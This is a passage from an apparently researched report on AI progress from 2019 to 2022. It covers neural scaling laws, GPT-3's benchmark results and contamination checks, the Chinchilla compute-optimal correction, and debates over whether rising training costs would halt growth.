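Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), mostly from OpenAI, covered a far wider range in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers with anywhere from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They also varied the network's shape and the number of examples it processed at each step. They kept the vocabulary the same throughout, and in most runs the model read 1,024 tokens at a time and trained for 250,000 steps.

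They fitted three formulas for the loss, one for each thing that might limit a model:

$$L(N)=\left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

$$L(D)=\left(\frac{5.4\times10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095}$$

$$L(C)=\left(\frac{3.1\times10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, excluding those that only convert tokens into numbers. $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $C$ is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. The first two formulas each apply when nothing else limits the model's performance, and the third applies when the laboratory chooses the best model size for its compute. The exponents are the useful part because the large constants depend on the vocabulary.

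If a laboratory multiplies its compute by ten, the loss falls by 11 percent, since $10^{-0.050}=0.89$. Halving the loss would take about a million ($2^{20}$) times as much compute.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2's 1.5 billion. The first formula gives a factor of $117^{-0.076}=0.70$, so the loss falls by 30 percent, from about 2.30 to 1.60, and perplexity falls from 10 to 5.

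The 30 percent figure is probably too optimistic, because it assumes unlimited text. With too little text a model overfits, learning peculiarities of its training examples that don't hold elsewhere. Under the paper's rule for avoiding this, a model with 175 billion parameters needs about a trillion tokens, but OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 175 billion parameters needs 135 times the compute of one with 1.3 billion trained on the same amount of text. For that increase, the compute formula gives a more realistic fall in loss of 22 percent.

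At a fixed number of parameters, the shape of the network had surprisingly little effect on the loss, even when the ratio of width to depth changed by a factor of 40. A wide network with six layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 layers. This mattered for the forecast because BERT's results had suggested that new ideas helped more than size, and nobody can predict when new ideas will come. Kaplan and colleagues gave a reason to expect progress even without them. Models trained only on the web pages also improved on books and Wikipedia at nearly the same rate, so they were learning more than patterns specific to one collection of text.

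The paper also gave advice on how to spend a larger budget, based on a formula that combines model size with the number of training steps $S$:

$$L(N,S)=\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.077}+\left(\frac{S_c}{S}\right)^{0.76}$$

The second term is the loss due to incomplete training, and it shrinks quickly. The first term shrinks slowly, and only a larger model reduces it. It was therefore best to train a very large model and stop while its loss was still about 10 percent above its eventual level. With ten times the compute, a laboratory should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this seems to contradict the exponents, since the same relative increase in data lowers the loss more than an increase in parameters does. But the data formula describes models that train until they stop improving, which takes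 compute that a larger model could use better.

The group had no solid theory of why the laws held, as they acknowledged, so they could not reliably tell when the laws would stop holding. Their formulas contradict each other if extended far enough. If data grows as slowly as the group recommended, the compute formula eventually predicts a lower loss than the data formula allows. The two curves cross at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, although either figure could be wrong by a factor of ten.

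Kaplan and colleagues described the point where the trend might end as still many orders of magnitude away. OpenAI announced GPT-3 only four months after their paper. Training it took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, by their rule of six operations per parameter per training token. A careful reader in January 2020 could have expected larger models to keep improving for a while, but also had reason to worry that the trend might end before 2022.

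### How a small fall in loss can bring new abilities

A fall of 20 or 30 percent in the loss can reflect large gains in difficult skills, because the loss is an average over all tokens and most tokens don't depend on any such skill. Suppose that one token in a thousand can be predicted well only by following an argument, and that a model's probability for the right answer there rises from 10 to 90 percent. The model now usually succeeds at a skill it used to usually fail at, but the average loss falls by only 0.002. That is about a tenth of a percent of GPT-2's loss in the worked example, too little to notice on a graph.

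Gwern similarly argued in 2022 that learning facts lowers the loss a great deal, while reasoning well only occasionally helps predict the next token. A model may therefore have to learn an enormous number of facts before reasoning becomes worth learning.

Performance on tasks with several steps can also change suddenly. A model that gets each step of a ten-step task right 80 percent of the time completes the task 11 percent of the time. At 95 percent accuracy per step, it completes the task 60 percent of the time.

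For the same reason, the scaling laws can't show which abilities will appear at a given size. Many combinations of strengths and weaknesses produce the same average loss. Kaplan and colleagues compared the loss to economic growth, which is smooth and doesn't reveal which inventions are behind it. Supporting the progress claim requires better test scores as well as a lower loss, so someone had to build a much larger model and test it.

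### GPT-3 at eight sizes

OpenAI published that experiment in May 2020. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, using nearly the same design as GPT-2. Each model processed 300 billion tokens of filtered web pages, books and Wikipedia. The loss followed the power law over another hundredfold increase in compute, with only small deviations. On the Penn Treebank, a collection of text that predates the modern web, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 35.8 and the largest new model had 20.5, a 16 percent fall in loss.

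The group tested the models without fine-tuning them. They placed solved examples, typically between 10 and 100, before each question and let the model continue the text, a method called few-shot testing. The parameters never change, so anything the model picks up from the examples is lost before the next test. In zero-shot testing, the model gets only an instruction.

The next table gives the percentage of few-shot answers that were correct at each model size. The second task is to recover a word such as "succession" from a version with a random symbol or space between each letter and the next.

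| Parameters | Trivia questions | Removing inserted symbols | Two-digit addition | Reversing a word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| 350 million | 16.3 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| 760 million | 26.5 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 32.1 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| 2.7 billion | 42.3 | 6.6 | 8.9 | 0.2 |
| 6.7 billion | 51.6 | 11.0 | 11.9 | 0.3 |
| 13 billion | 57.5 | 27.3 | 55.5 | 0.4 |
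| 175 billion | 71.2 | 67.2 | 100.0 | 0.4 |

Trivia scores rose with every increase in size. Addition accuracy barely improved until 6.7 billion parameters, then rose from 12 to 56 percent when the model roughly doubled in size. The last row exaggerates such jumps, because the largest model is more than 13 times the size of the one above it, while the other steps are two- or threefold. The jump in addition is still hard to dismiss, since almost half of it came from one of the smaller steps. Strict marking contributes to the jump, because an answer with one wrong digit counts as completely wrong.

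The first six rows alone give little reason to predict that the largest model would add two-digit numbers perfectly. It also got 80 percent of three-digit additions right, but only about a quarter of four-digit ones.

On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word, GPT-3 scored 76.2 percent when given no examples and 86.4 percent when given some, up from a record of 68.0. Progress on the test had seemed to stall before then, because one record-setting model was about twice the size of the previous record holder but gained only 1.5 points. Yonatan Bisk and several co-authors had argued from this small gain that adding far more hardware and data was not the way forward.

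Part of the apparent stall came from how researchers posed the question. Without solved examples, the prompt doesn't show that the passage must end after one more word, so a language model also gives some probability to longer continuations. When the prompt included examples, even the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 scored 78.1, well above the old record set by a 17-billion-parameter model. Size also mattered, since the format with examples raised the largest model's score by 10 points but lowered the smallest model's by about 20.

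GPT-3 also did much better than GPT-2 on other tests. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, GPT-2 had scored 70.7 percent, while GPT-3 scored between 88 and 90, a few points below the human score. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages, the score rose from 55 to 85, within three points of the human score. GPT-3 answered 65 percent of analogy questions from the American college entrance test correctly, compared with 57 percent for the average applicant. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* noted that, averaged over 42 tests, accuracy rose faster with model size when the prompt included examples (few-shot) than when it didn't (zero-shot), so larger models made better use of examples.

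Brown and colleagues also asked groups of about 80 Americans to tell real news articles from generated ones of about 200 words. People were right 86 percent of the time about articles from a deliberately bad model, 76 percent for the smallest version of GPT-3, and 52 percent for the largest, where guessing would give 50. They were also right 52 percent of the time when the largest model wrote articles of about 500 words. The experiment is a useful addition to the benchmarks because the models weren't trained for it and people judged the results. However, it tested only whether the articles seemed human, and the generated ones could contain invented facts.

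Another small experiment is relevant to Marcus's complaint that deep learning couldn't learn a word from its definition. The group defined invented words, such as "screeg" for swinging a sword at something, and asked GPT-3 to use each one in a sentence. Every sentence was at least plausible, and the group reported all of them without retrying any. However, the group tested only a few words, and using a new word in a sentence is easier than reasoning with it.

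*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports a discussion of GPT-3 in which several participants expected language models to keep improving well beyond its size. One compared such models to particle accelerators, because both need large teams with many kinds of expertise.

### What GPT-3 still could not do

On WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4 percent, no better than chance. Rewording the question didn't help. On ANLI, a deliberately difficult test of whether one statement follows from another, every smaller version of GPT-3 scored at about chance. The largest version closed almost half the gap between chance and the best existing system on the hardest round. On reading questions from high-school English exams, GPT-3 scored 46.8 percent, while the best fine-tuned system scored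 90. It also had trouble with questions about everyday physics, such as whether cheese will melt in a fridge.

Brown and colleagues suspected that some of these failures occurred because GPT-3 processes text from left to right, which may make it hard to look back and compare two sentences, whereas BERT uses the words on both sides. Reversing a word is hard because GPT-3 receives whole words or large fragments rather than letters. A fine-tuned BERT scored 69.6 percent on WiC, so at least that failure came from GPT-3's design and way of answering, and was weak evidence of a limit on language models in general.

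The group nevertheless expected the approach to reach a limit eventually. Training on text weights every token equally and gives the model no experience of the physical world. They thought developers would probably have to add something, such as goals learned from people, reinforcement learning or images. Marcus had argued something fairly similar in 2018. But they gave no date for the limit, and their results showed no sign that it was near.

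### Benchmark scores during the window

The GPT-3 paper also compared the model with systems fine-tuned for SuperGLUE. By then, harder benchmarks such as MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) were coming into use. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, with four options each, so random guessing scores about 25 percent on average. DeepMind announced Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, in *Scaling Language Models* in December 2021. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports that a later model, Chinchilla, scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, more than seven points above Gopher. This implies that Gopher scored below 60.5 percent.

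| Date | Benchmark | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | GLUE | GPT | 72.8 |
| October 2018 | GLUE | BERT | 80.5 |
| May 2019 | GLUE | People | 87.1 |
| July 2019 | GLUE | A model above the human score | 88.4 |
| 2019 | SuperGLUE | BERT with extra training | 71.5 |
| 2019 | SuperGLUE | People | 89.8 |
| May 2020 | SuperGLUE | GPT-3, without fine-tuning | 71.8 |
| May 2020 | SuperGLUE | Best fine-tuned system | 89.0 |
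| Early 2021 | SuperGLUE | DeBERTa | 90.3 |
| December 2021 | MMLU | Gopher | About 60 |

Fine-tuned systems gained more than 17 points on SuperGLUE in about a year. GPT-3, given only a few examples of each task, still scored 18 points below people in the middle of the 2019–2021 period.

GPT-3 needed only 32 labelled examples for each of eight tasks to match the 71.5 scored by a BERT system that had trained on about 630,000. This was the first strong evidence that larger models could help users who have few labelled examples.

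In December 2021, Gopher scored 60%, which is well above guessing, but it got four in ten questions wrong. Language models therefore still had plenty of room to improve, even though they had passed the human scores on two older benchmarks.

### Shortcuts, leaked answers and retired benchmarks

The shortcuts that worried Marcus are easier to learn during fine-tuning, because the model sees thousands of questions written in the same way. Brown and colleagues warned that this risk grows when a large model is trained on a narrow set of examples, and that even a human-level score may overstate ability. GPT-3 saw only 32 examples, which gave it far fewer chances to learn shortcuts, so its 71.8 is better evidence of general ability than the same score from a fine-tuned system. DeBERTa was fine-tuned, so its score of 90.3, slightly above the human score, may overstate its ability.

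Winogrande is a harder version of the Winograd test, made up of questions selected to be difficult for existing models. GPT-3 scored 77.7 percent on it, about 11 points lower than on the original, while people scored 94 percent. Some of GPT-3's success on the original test probably came from questions it could answer using shortcuts. But shortcuts don't explain why scores on Winogrande also rose fairly smoothly with model size.

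Leaked test questions were a serious concern for GPT-3 because its training data included a large part of the web. OpenAI had tried to remove any overlap with the tests before training, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have been too expensive. Instead, OpenAI flagged every test item that shared a run of 13 words with the training data and scored the model again on the rest. This flagged more than half of the items in a quarter of the benchmarks. In most cases, the score on the remaining items was almost the same as on the full test.

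GPT-3's training data contained 132 of the 273 Winograd questions, although in a different format. Its score fell by 2.6 percent on the questions that did not overlap with the training data, and by 3 points in the same comparison on a test of everyday physics. The researchers marked both results as doubtful and left out several tests based on Wikipedia because the model had read almost all of the text. The overlap check also flagged more than 90 percent of items in three reading tests, but in the cases the researchers inspected, the model had seen only the passages and not the questions or answers.

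The group searched the training data for the three-digit arithmetic problems in their test. They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions, far too few to explain scores above 80 percent. The model's mistakes also often came from failing to carry a one, as we would expect if it were calculating imperfectly rather than looking up answers.

The group acknowledged that this check could miss the effect of memorisation if the clean items happened to be easier than the others. That is unlikely to have happened on dozens of tests at once, however. Leaks probably raised a few of GPT-3's scores by a few points, which is small compared with its lead over GPT-2.

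The way researchers replace benchmarks can also make progress look faster than it is. They choose tasks that current models fail, as they did for SuperGLUE, so scores on a new benchmark start low and have a lot of room to rise. Researchers lose interest once models pass the human score, so the published record contains many rapid gains. A benchmark on which scores barely move for years may attract little attention.

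Selection of this kind can't explain all of the improvement, because a test chosen for its difficulty could have stayed difficult. Loss on the Penn Treebank also avoids the problem, because researchers compiled that text in the 1990s, long before anyone could have chosen it to suit transformers. GPT-3's 16 percent improvement on it is probably the cleanest single measure of progress between 2019 and 2020.

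### The correction of 2022

In March 2022, three months after the window closed, DeepMind showed that laboratories had been following poor advice about model size. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, its researchers trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that data should grow as fast as the model. The difference from Kaplan's advice becomes large as budgets rise:

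| With 100 times the compute | Increase in model size | Increase in training data |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's advice (2020) | 29 times | 3.5 times |
| DeepMind's advice (2022) | 10 times | 10 times |

Chinchilla was trained with the same compute budget as Gopher. *EfficientLLM* (2025) reports that Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat both Gopher and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG, outperforming Gopher on a wide range of tests. It was also cheaper to run because it was smaller.

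Chinchilla had 20 training tokens per parameter, and GPT-3 had fewer than two. At Chinchilla's ratio, GPT-3's compute could have trained a model with about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, and that model would probably have outperformed GPT-3.

Part of the explanation is probably how Kaplan's group ran their experiments. During training, developers gradually reduce the learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each step. Most of the group's runs followed the same 250,000-step schedule for reducing it. A model measured partway through such a run does worse than it would if the schedule had ended there, so short training runs looked less effective than they were. As a result, small compute budgets seemed best used on small models trained for a long time, and the ideal model size seemed to grow faster with the budget than it does.

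Hestness and colleagues had seen an early hint of the problem in 2017, when they found that data needed to grow faster than model size. Kaplan and colleagues noted that this disagreed with their own results but did not resolve the disagreement.

The correction strengthens the claim of progress. Larger models improved quickly between 2019 and 2021 even though laboratories were using their compute inefficiently, and the discovery gave laboratories a way to improve them further without a larger budget. It also shows that the number of parameters is a poor measure of progress. Someone who had forecast a trillion-parameter model by 2021 could have wrongly concluded, when none appeared, that language models were stalling.

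In 2022, Gwern expected parameter counts to stop growing in models that use all of their parameters on every token. According to a note he added later, leading models by 2025 combined many small networks and ran only some of them at a time, so their total size is hard to compare with GPT-3's. The ways people use language models have also changed. *Agentic Large Language Models*, from October 2026, still presents Kaplan's formulas but is about models that carry out tasks as agents rather than only continuing a text.

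## Whether growth in training cost could continue

Language models improved as laboratories trained them with more compute, which made training more expensive. In 2019, several people who funded AI research or sold hardware for it warned that the largest experiments would soon cost more than anyone could afford. If they were right, language models could have stalled before 2022 even though the scaling laws still held.

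### The affordability argument

Jerome Pesenti ran AI at Facebook, one of the few companies that could pay for the largest experiments. At a conference in July 2019, he said that Facebook and Google were already reaching the most compute they could afford for one experiment (VentureBeat, 2019). In December he told *Wired* (2019) that a top experiment cost seven figures and that the cost was rising tenfold every year, but that nobody could afford nine or ten figures. He concluded that the field was going to "hit the wall" and in many ways already had.

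Seven figures covers anything from $1 million to just under $10 million. The table carries two starting costs forward at Pesenti's rate:

| Year | Starting at $1 million | Starting at $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 million | $5 million |
| 2020 | $10 million | $50 million |
| 2021 | $100 million | $500 million |
| 2022 | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| 2023 | $10 billion | $50 billion |

Either way, the cost reaches nine figures in 2021, within the forecast period, and ten figures a year later. The exact spending limit makes little difference, because a company willing to pay ten times more than Pesenti thought possible could keep up this growth for only one more year. The scaling laws seem to make the problem worse, since each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss only a little.

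In July, Pesenti had said that more compute still brought gains and that Facebook would keep using more of it, but at a slower pace. His argument is therefore better evidence for a slowdown than for a complete stall.

Naveen Rao, who ran Intel's AI products group, made a similar argument about hardware that November. BigDATAwire's *Deep Learning Has Hit a Wall, Intel's Rao Says* (2019) quotes him as saying that the number of parameters in the largest networks was growing about tenfold a year, and that ten billion was the most existing hardware could handle. When a model is too big for one processor's memory, engineers have to split it across many processors, which exchange results at every training step. Rao said the bottleneck for Intel's biggest customers was the speed of moving data between racks of servers. A larger budget alone would not solve this problem, because buying more processors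 helps little if they spend their time waiting for data.

Rao was promoting Intel's new AI chips at the same event, but the difficulty was real. Six months later, however, OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had 17.5 times as many parameters as Rao's maximum. Lohn and Musser (2022) note in *AI and Compute*, a Georgetown University study, that the system that trained GPT-3 was effectively one of the five largest supercomputers in the world.

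Researchers outside the big companies had less money. Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues warned in *Green AI* (2019) that rising costs were making it hard for academics and students to take part in deep learning research, and proposed that papers report a "price tag" for their results. This was a serious problem for universities, but language models could keep improving as long as a few rich laboratories kept paying.

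### The data behind the tenfold rise

Pesenti took his growth rate from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018). It estimated the training compute of well-known systems from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, in 2017. When a paper described the network fully, OpenAI counted the operations. Otherwise, it multiplied the number of processors by their speed and the training time, usually assuming that the processors ran at a third of full speed. The two methods gave similar estimates for AlexNet, 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

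Compute had grown more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. The yearly factor is

$$2^{12/3.4}\approx 11.5$$

which OpenAI rounded to ten. Over the three years of the forecast window, the same rate would multiply compute by about 1,500.

Better chips explained some of this growth, but OpenAI wrote that most of it came from researchers using more chips at once and accepting the cost. AlexNet trained on two graphics processors for five or six days, while a 2019 image-recognition system used about 1,000 of Google's specialised chips for six days. Running 500 times as many chips costs roughly 500 times as much.

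OpenAI still thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon. It believed that the hardware for the largest training runs cost only single-digit millions of dollars to buy. Most neural-network computing went into running finished models for users, so companies could move some of those chips to training or afford to buy many more. The world spent about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware, so absolute limits were far away. But if growth continued at the same rate, the cost of a $10 million experiment would reach that $1 trillion in about five years, after five tenfold increases.

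An addendum extended OpenAI's data back to 1959. Before 2012, training compute had doubled about every two years, in line with improving chips, and OpenAI saw little sign of the AI winters in the graph. The data are too coarse to show that a funding collapse would do little to slow the growth of training compute, because OpenAI aimed only to get the older figures right to within a factor of ten. If AI budgets had halved for a few years, the graph would probably not have shown it.

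### Early estimates of when growth would stop

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out how long anyone could pay for this growth. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including preliminary runs. The price of compute was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, depending on whether one used the long-run or the recent rate. Setting this against the growth in compute, Carey calculated that the largest experiment became ten times more expensive every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (He made a small error, and the correct range is about 1.05 to 1.3, which hardly changes his dates.)

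He then estimated how long companies and the United States government could afford the growth. Amazon and Google each spent around $20 billion a year on research and development, and the government might spend $200 billion, or 1 percent of national output, the same share it spent at the peak of the atomic bomb project. Training costs would reach the companies' limit in about 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government's in 5 to 6. New chips a thousand times more cost-effective than expected would add another three or four years.

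Counting from July 2018, companies could therefore have followed the trend until 2022 or early 2023, just past the end of the forecast window, but Amazon or Google would have had to spend a full year's research budget on one experiment. Pesenti's limit of about $100 million is only ten times the cost of AlphaGo Zero, so the trend would have reached it by the end of 2019. Carey offered his dates as upper limits. Greg Brockman of OpenAI, however, told a congressional hearing that he expected the trend to continue for five years on existing hardware technology.

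In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Ben Garfinkel drew a pessimistic conclusion from the same data. He argued that if compute had been growing faster than people thought, they had overestimated both how much progress each increase in compute brought and how long the growth could last. He expected progress to slow fairly soon, at a disappointing level, unless something major changed. He compared AI with drug development, where people usually treat fast-growing research spending as a bad sign.

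This was a good reason not to predict rapid progress from the OpenAI graph. It applied less to language models, whose recent improvement had used little compute. OpenAI estimated that training the 2017 transformer took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 1/20,000 of what AlphaGo Zero used. A few days after Garfinkel revised his essay in February 2019, OpenAI published results for GPT-2 at four sizes. These were direct evidence of what larger language models could do, so people did not have to infer it from the history of Go programs.

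### The Computational Limits of Deep Learning

The most detailed case for a slowdown was *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, July 2020), which examined 1,058 papers to see how much compute each improvement had needed. It began with a theoretical minimum for the compute required. If a network is to have more parameters than training examples, its parameters must grow along with the data. Training compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by examples, so it grows with the square of the number of examples. Error falls at best in inverse proportion to the square root of that number, so halving it takes at least four times the data and 16 times the compute.

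In practice progress had cost far more:

| Area | Compute grows with performance to the power of | Compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum | 4 | 16 times |
| Question answering | 7.7 | about 200 times |
| Image recognition | 9 | about 500 times |
| Object detection, translation and finding names in text | about 50 | about $10^{15}$ times |

Thompson and colleagues used these figures to estimate the cost of a single training run. In their less extreme projection, cutting the error on a question-answering test from 4.6 to 2 percent would cost about $10 million, and reaching 1 percent would cost about $10 billion. Reducing the error measure for English-to-French translation from 54 to 30 percent would cost $1 quadrillion, more than ten times the output of the world economy. They did not expect anyone to pay such sums, and concluded that deep learning would have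 to become much more efficient or give way to other methods.

The powers near 50 are probably too high. Few papers reported their compute in detail, so the group often had to estimate it from the hardware and training time. Random errors in those estimates flatten the fitted line, which makes each improvement appear to need more compute than it does. The papers also used many different designs, whereas OpenAI's language experiments changed the size of one design at a time.

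Even an accurate estimate of the power relating compute to performance would not show that progress was about to stop. Under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, the compute required rises as the 20th power of the improvement in loss, so by this measure language was a worse prospect than image recognition. But GPT-3 had already gained many abilities from a fall in loss of well under half, and its developers could afford the increase in compute because earlier language models had cost so little to train.

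### What happened to the largest training runs

AlphaGo Zero, which appeared in October 2017, used about 1,860 petaflop/s-days of compute by Carey's estimate. GPT-3 appeared 31 months later, in May 2020, and used 3,640, about twice as much. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months, it would have risen about 550-fold over that period.

Lohn and Musser, by contrast, wrote that the trend had continued more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3, although the model used 3,640 petaflop/s-days and their trend line predicted 20,000. They could say this because their line passes far below AlphaGo Zero, which used 50 times the roughly 36 petaflop/s-days that the line gives when extended back to October 2017. Growth therefore appears to halt abruptly when measured from AlphaGo Zero, but only to fall slightly behind schedule when measured against the fitted line.

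By the end of 2021, training compute was far below the trend, whichever line was used. Lohn and Musser's line reached just over a million petaflop/s-days, which would have cost more than $450 million at Google's rental prices. Gopher, announced that December, took about 5,800, assuming six operations per parameter for each training token. The sceptics were right that the overall trend could not last, and it ended well before companies reached the spending limits Carey had calculated.

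*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) re-estimated the growth in training compute using 123 systems, compared with the 15 OpenAI had used. It found that a separate group of very large projects began with AlphaGo in late 2015, and that their training compute then grew more slowly than that of other systems.

| Trend | Doubling time in months | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
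|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's estimate, 2012–2018 | 3.4 | 11.5 times | 1,500 times |
| Language systems, 2009–2022 | 4.8 | 5.7 times | 180 times |
| Ordinary systems, 2010–2022 | 5.7 | 4.3 times | 80 times |
| Very large systems, 2015–2022 | 9.9 | 2.3 times | 12 times |

The larger dataset supports OpenAI's calculation, giving a doubling time of 3.7 months from AlexNet to the end of 2017. But those years included the jump to AlphaGo-sized budgets, so extending the trend meant assuming that such jumps would continue.

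The figure for very large systems is the least certain, because it comes from only 16 systems and its 95 percent interval runs from 7.7 to 17.1 months. Sevilla and colleagues also picked out these systems by eye, then chose a statistical cut-off that matched. They suggested several reasons for the slower growth, including limited budgets and the difficulty of splitting a huge model across many processors, which were Pesenti's and Rao's concerns. They also suggested a global chip shortage, which would have been hard to foresee in early 2019. In 2021 graphics processors in Germany and Austria sold for up to three times their list price.

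### Why language models still had room to grow

Within language models, compute grew even faster than OpenAI's trend:

| System | Date | Training compute in petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, for comparison | October 2017 | 1,860 |
| GPT | June 2018 | about 1 |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | about 30 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3,640 |
| Gopher | December 2021 | about 5,800 |

The figure for GPT assumes about 100 passes through its collection of books. The figure for GPT-2 is based on its computer time. OpenAI trained it for a week on 32 of Google's processors, according to a January 2026 note by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026). At full speed those processors would have done 94 petaflop/s-days, so at a third of full speed they would have done about 30. Both figures could be wrong by about a factor of two, but the growth is far too large for that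 to matter.

From GPT to GPT-3, training compute rose more than 3,000-fold in 23 months, doubling about every two months. Over the same period, the record for compute used to train any AI system roughly doubled. Language models' training compute could grow so much faster because it started far below that record.

GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train, by Karpathy's estimate. Pesenti's limit of $100 million was more than 2,000 times higher. A company willing to spend only as much as DeepMind had spent on AlphaGo Zero could have trained a language model with 60 times as much compute as GPT-2. A forecaster in February 2019 could have made a rough version of this comparison, since OpenAI had published its estimate of AlphaGo Zero's compute and GPT-2 was clearly much smaller. This was a strong reason to think that cost would not stop language models from improving within three years.

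Language models could catch up with the largest training budgets only once, and GPT-3 did so in May 2020. Gopher, published 19 months later, was only 1.6 times the size of GPT-3, whereas GPT-3 was 120 times the size of GPT-2. If GPT-2 had already cost as much to train as AlphaGo Zero, the sceptics' argument would have applied to language models from 2019.

### Cheaper hardware, better algorithms and larger budgets

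A laboratory can train a better model by spending more, by getting more compute for each dollar, or by finding a method that needs less compute. The affordability argument focused on spending, which is what changed between GPT-2 and GPT-3. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* puts the cost of training GPT-3 at $4.6 million, about 107 times the cost of GPT-2. Compute rose by a factor of about 120, so nearly all of the increase in compute came from a larger budget. Lohn and Musser's figure for GPT-3 is lower, at $1.65 million, but it assumes that every processor ran at full speed throughout.

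Hardware helped less. At Carey's rates, a fixed budget would buy between 1.8 and 5.6 times as much compute after three years, and the real gain was probably near the lower end for calculations at standard precision. Lohn and Musser found that Amazon's rental prices for graphics processors had not changed since at least 2017, and that Nvidia's main new chip of 2020 offered only 5 percent more calculations per dollar than its predecessor at standard precision. Most of the improvement came from using less precise numbers, which work well for neural networks. This let the newest chips train models two to three times faster than those of 2017, but there is a limit to how much developers can reduce the precision.

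Better algorithms may have contributed more. In Thompson and colleagues' image-recognition data, three years of better methods had the same effect as ten times the compute, although they were unsure whether this held for the best systems. Karpathy's note suggests something similar for language, since by January 2026 he could train a model that scored higher than GPT-2 for about $73, roughly 1/600 of the original cost. The cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year, or nearly 16 over three years, partly because hardware became cheaper. He was repeating an old result with seven years of hindsight, so the gain for a laboratory working on the newest models may have been smaller.

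Suppose that after February 2019 no laboratory had spent more on a training run than AlphaGo Zero's budget. Raising language model budgets to that level would still have allowed a 60-fold increase in compute, and better hardware and methods perhaps another 16-fold. Multiplied together, these gains would have been equivalent to nearly a thousand times GPT-2's compute by early 2022. Gopher used about 190 times GPT-2's compute, so a freeze on the largest budgets would not have prevented most of the growth that took place.

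Someone still had to pay 100 times more for a language model than OpenAI had paid for GPT-2. Sevilla and colleagues mention that by early 2022 OpenAI had received $500 million in cloud computing credits from Microsoft. That would cover about a hundred training runs at GPT-3's estimated price, but perhaps only one run of the size implied by Lohn and Musser's trend line for the end of 2021.

### Training costs after 2021

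Pesenti's claim that nobody could afford a nine-figure experiment later proved wrong. In April 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Still, costs had grown much more slowly than Pesenti feared. His tenfold yearly growth would have taken a top experiment to $10 billion or more by then.

Epoch AI's regularly updated *Trends in AI* page puts growth since 2020 in training compute for the leading language models at five times a year, and growth in training costs at 3.5 times a year. Developers rarely publish what a training run costs, so figures for 2025 and 2026 are mostly estimates. Starting from $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020, growth of 3.5 times a year gives about $2.4 billion in 2025 and $8.5 billion in 2026. These figures are probably too high, because GPT-3 was unusually large for its time, but even a tenth of them would be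 about $240 million and $850 million.

Whether anyone has spent $1 billion on an experiment depends on whether that means a year of research computing or the final training run for one model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, final training runs take only a minority of such spending, and the rest goes to smaller tests and other research. The final run for a single model probably cost less than $1 billion.

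The computers have also become more expensive. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the hardware cost of the leading machines doubled every year while their performance doubled every nine months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025.

The most a company can afford to spend on training a model depends on what it expects to earn from it, and those expectations rose as models improved. Pesenti had treated this limit as nearly fixed. In 2019, language models earned almost nothing, so this evidence was not yet available. A forecaster could only have noticed that large technology companies had far more money than they were spending on any one model.

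Pesenti later changed his view of scale but remained concerned about its cost. In an interview with Weights & Biases after he left Facebook, by then renamed Meta, he said that scale was "working amazingly well" and that he would not have predicted the progress a year earlier. He called the cost of Meta's newest computing cluster staggering and worried that few organisations could pay for such machines, but he did not see how the field could avoid them when they worked so well.

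## Investment, hiring, research activity and commercial use

The strict test for an AI winter requires funding to halve and stay down for a second year. We can check this because we have investment figures for every year of the forecast window and the four years after it.

### Global investment from 2018 to 2025

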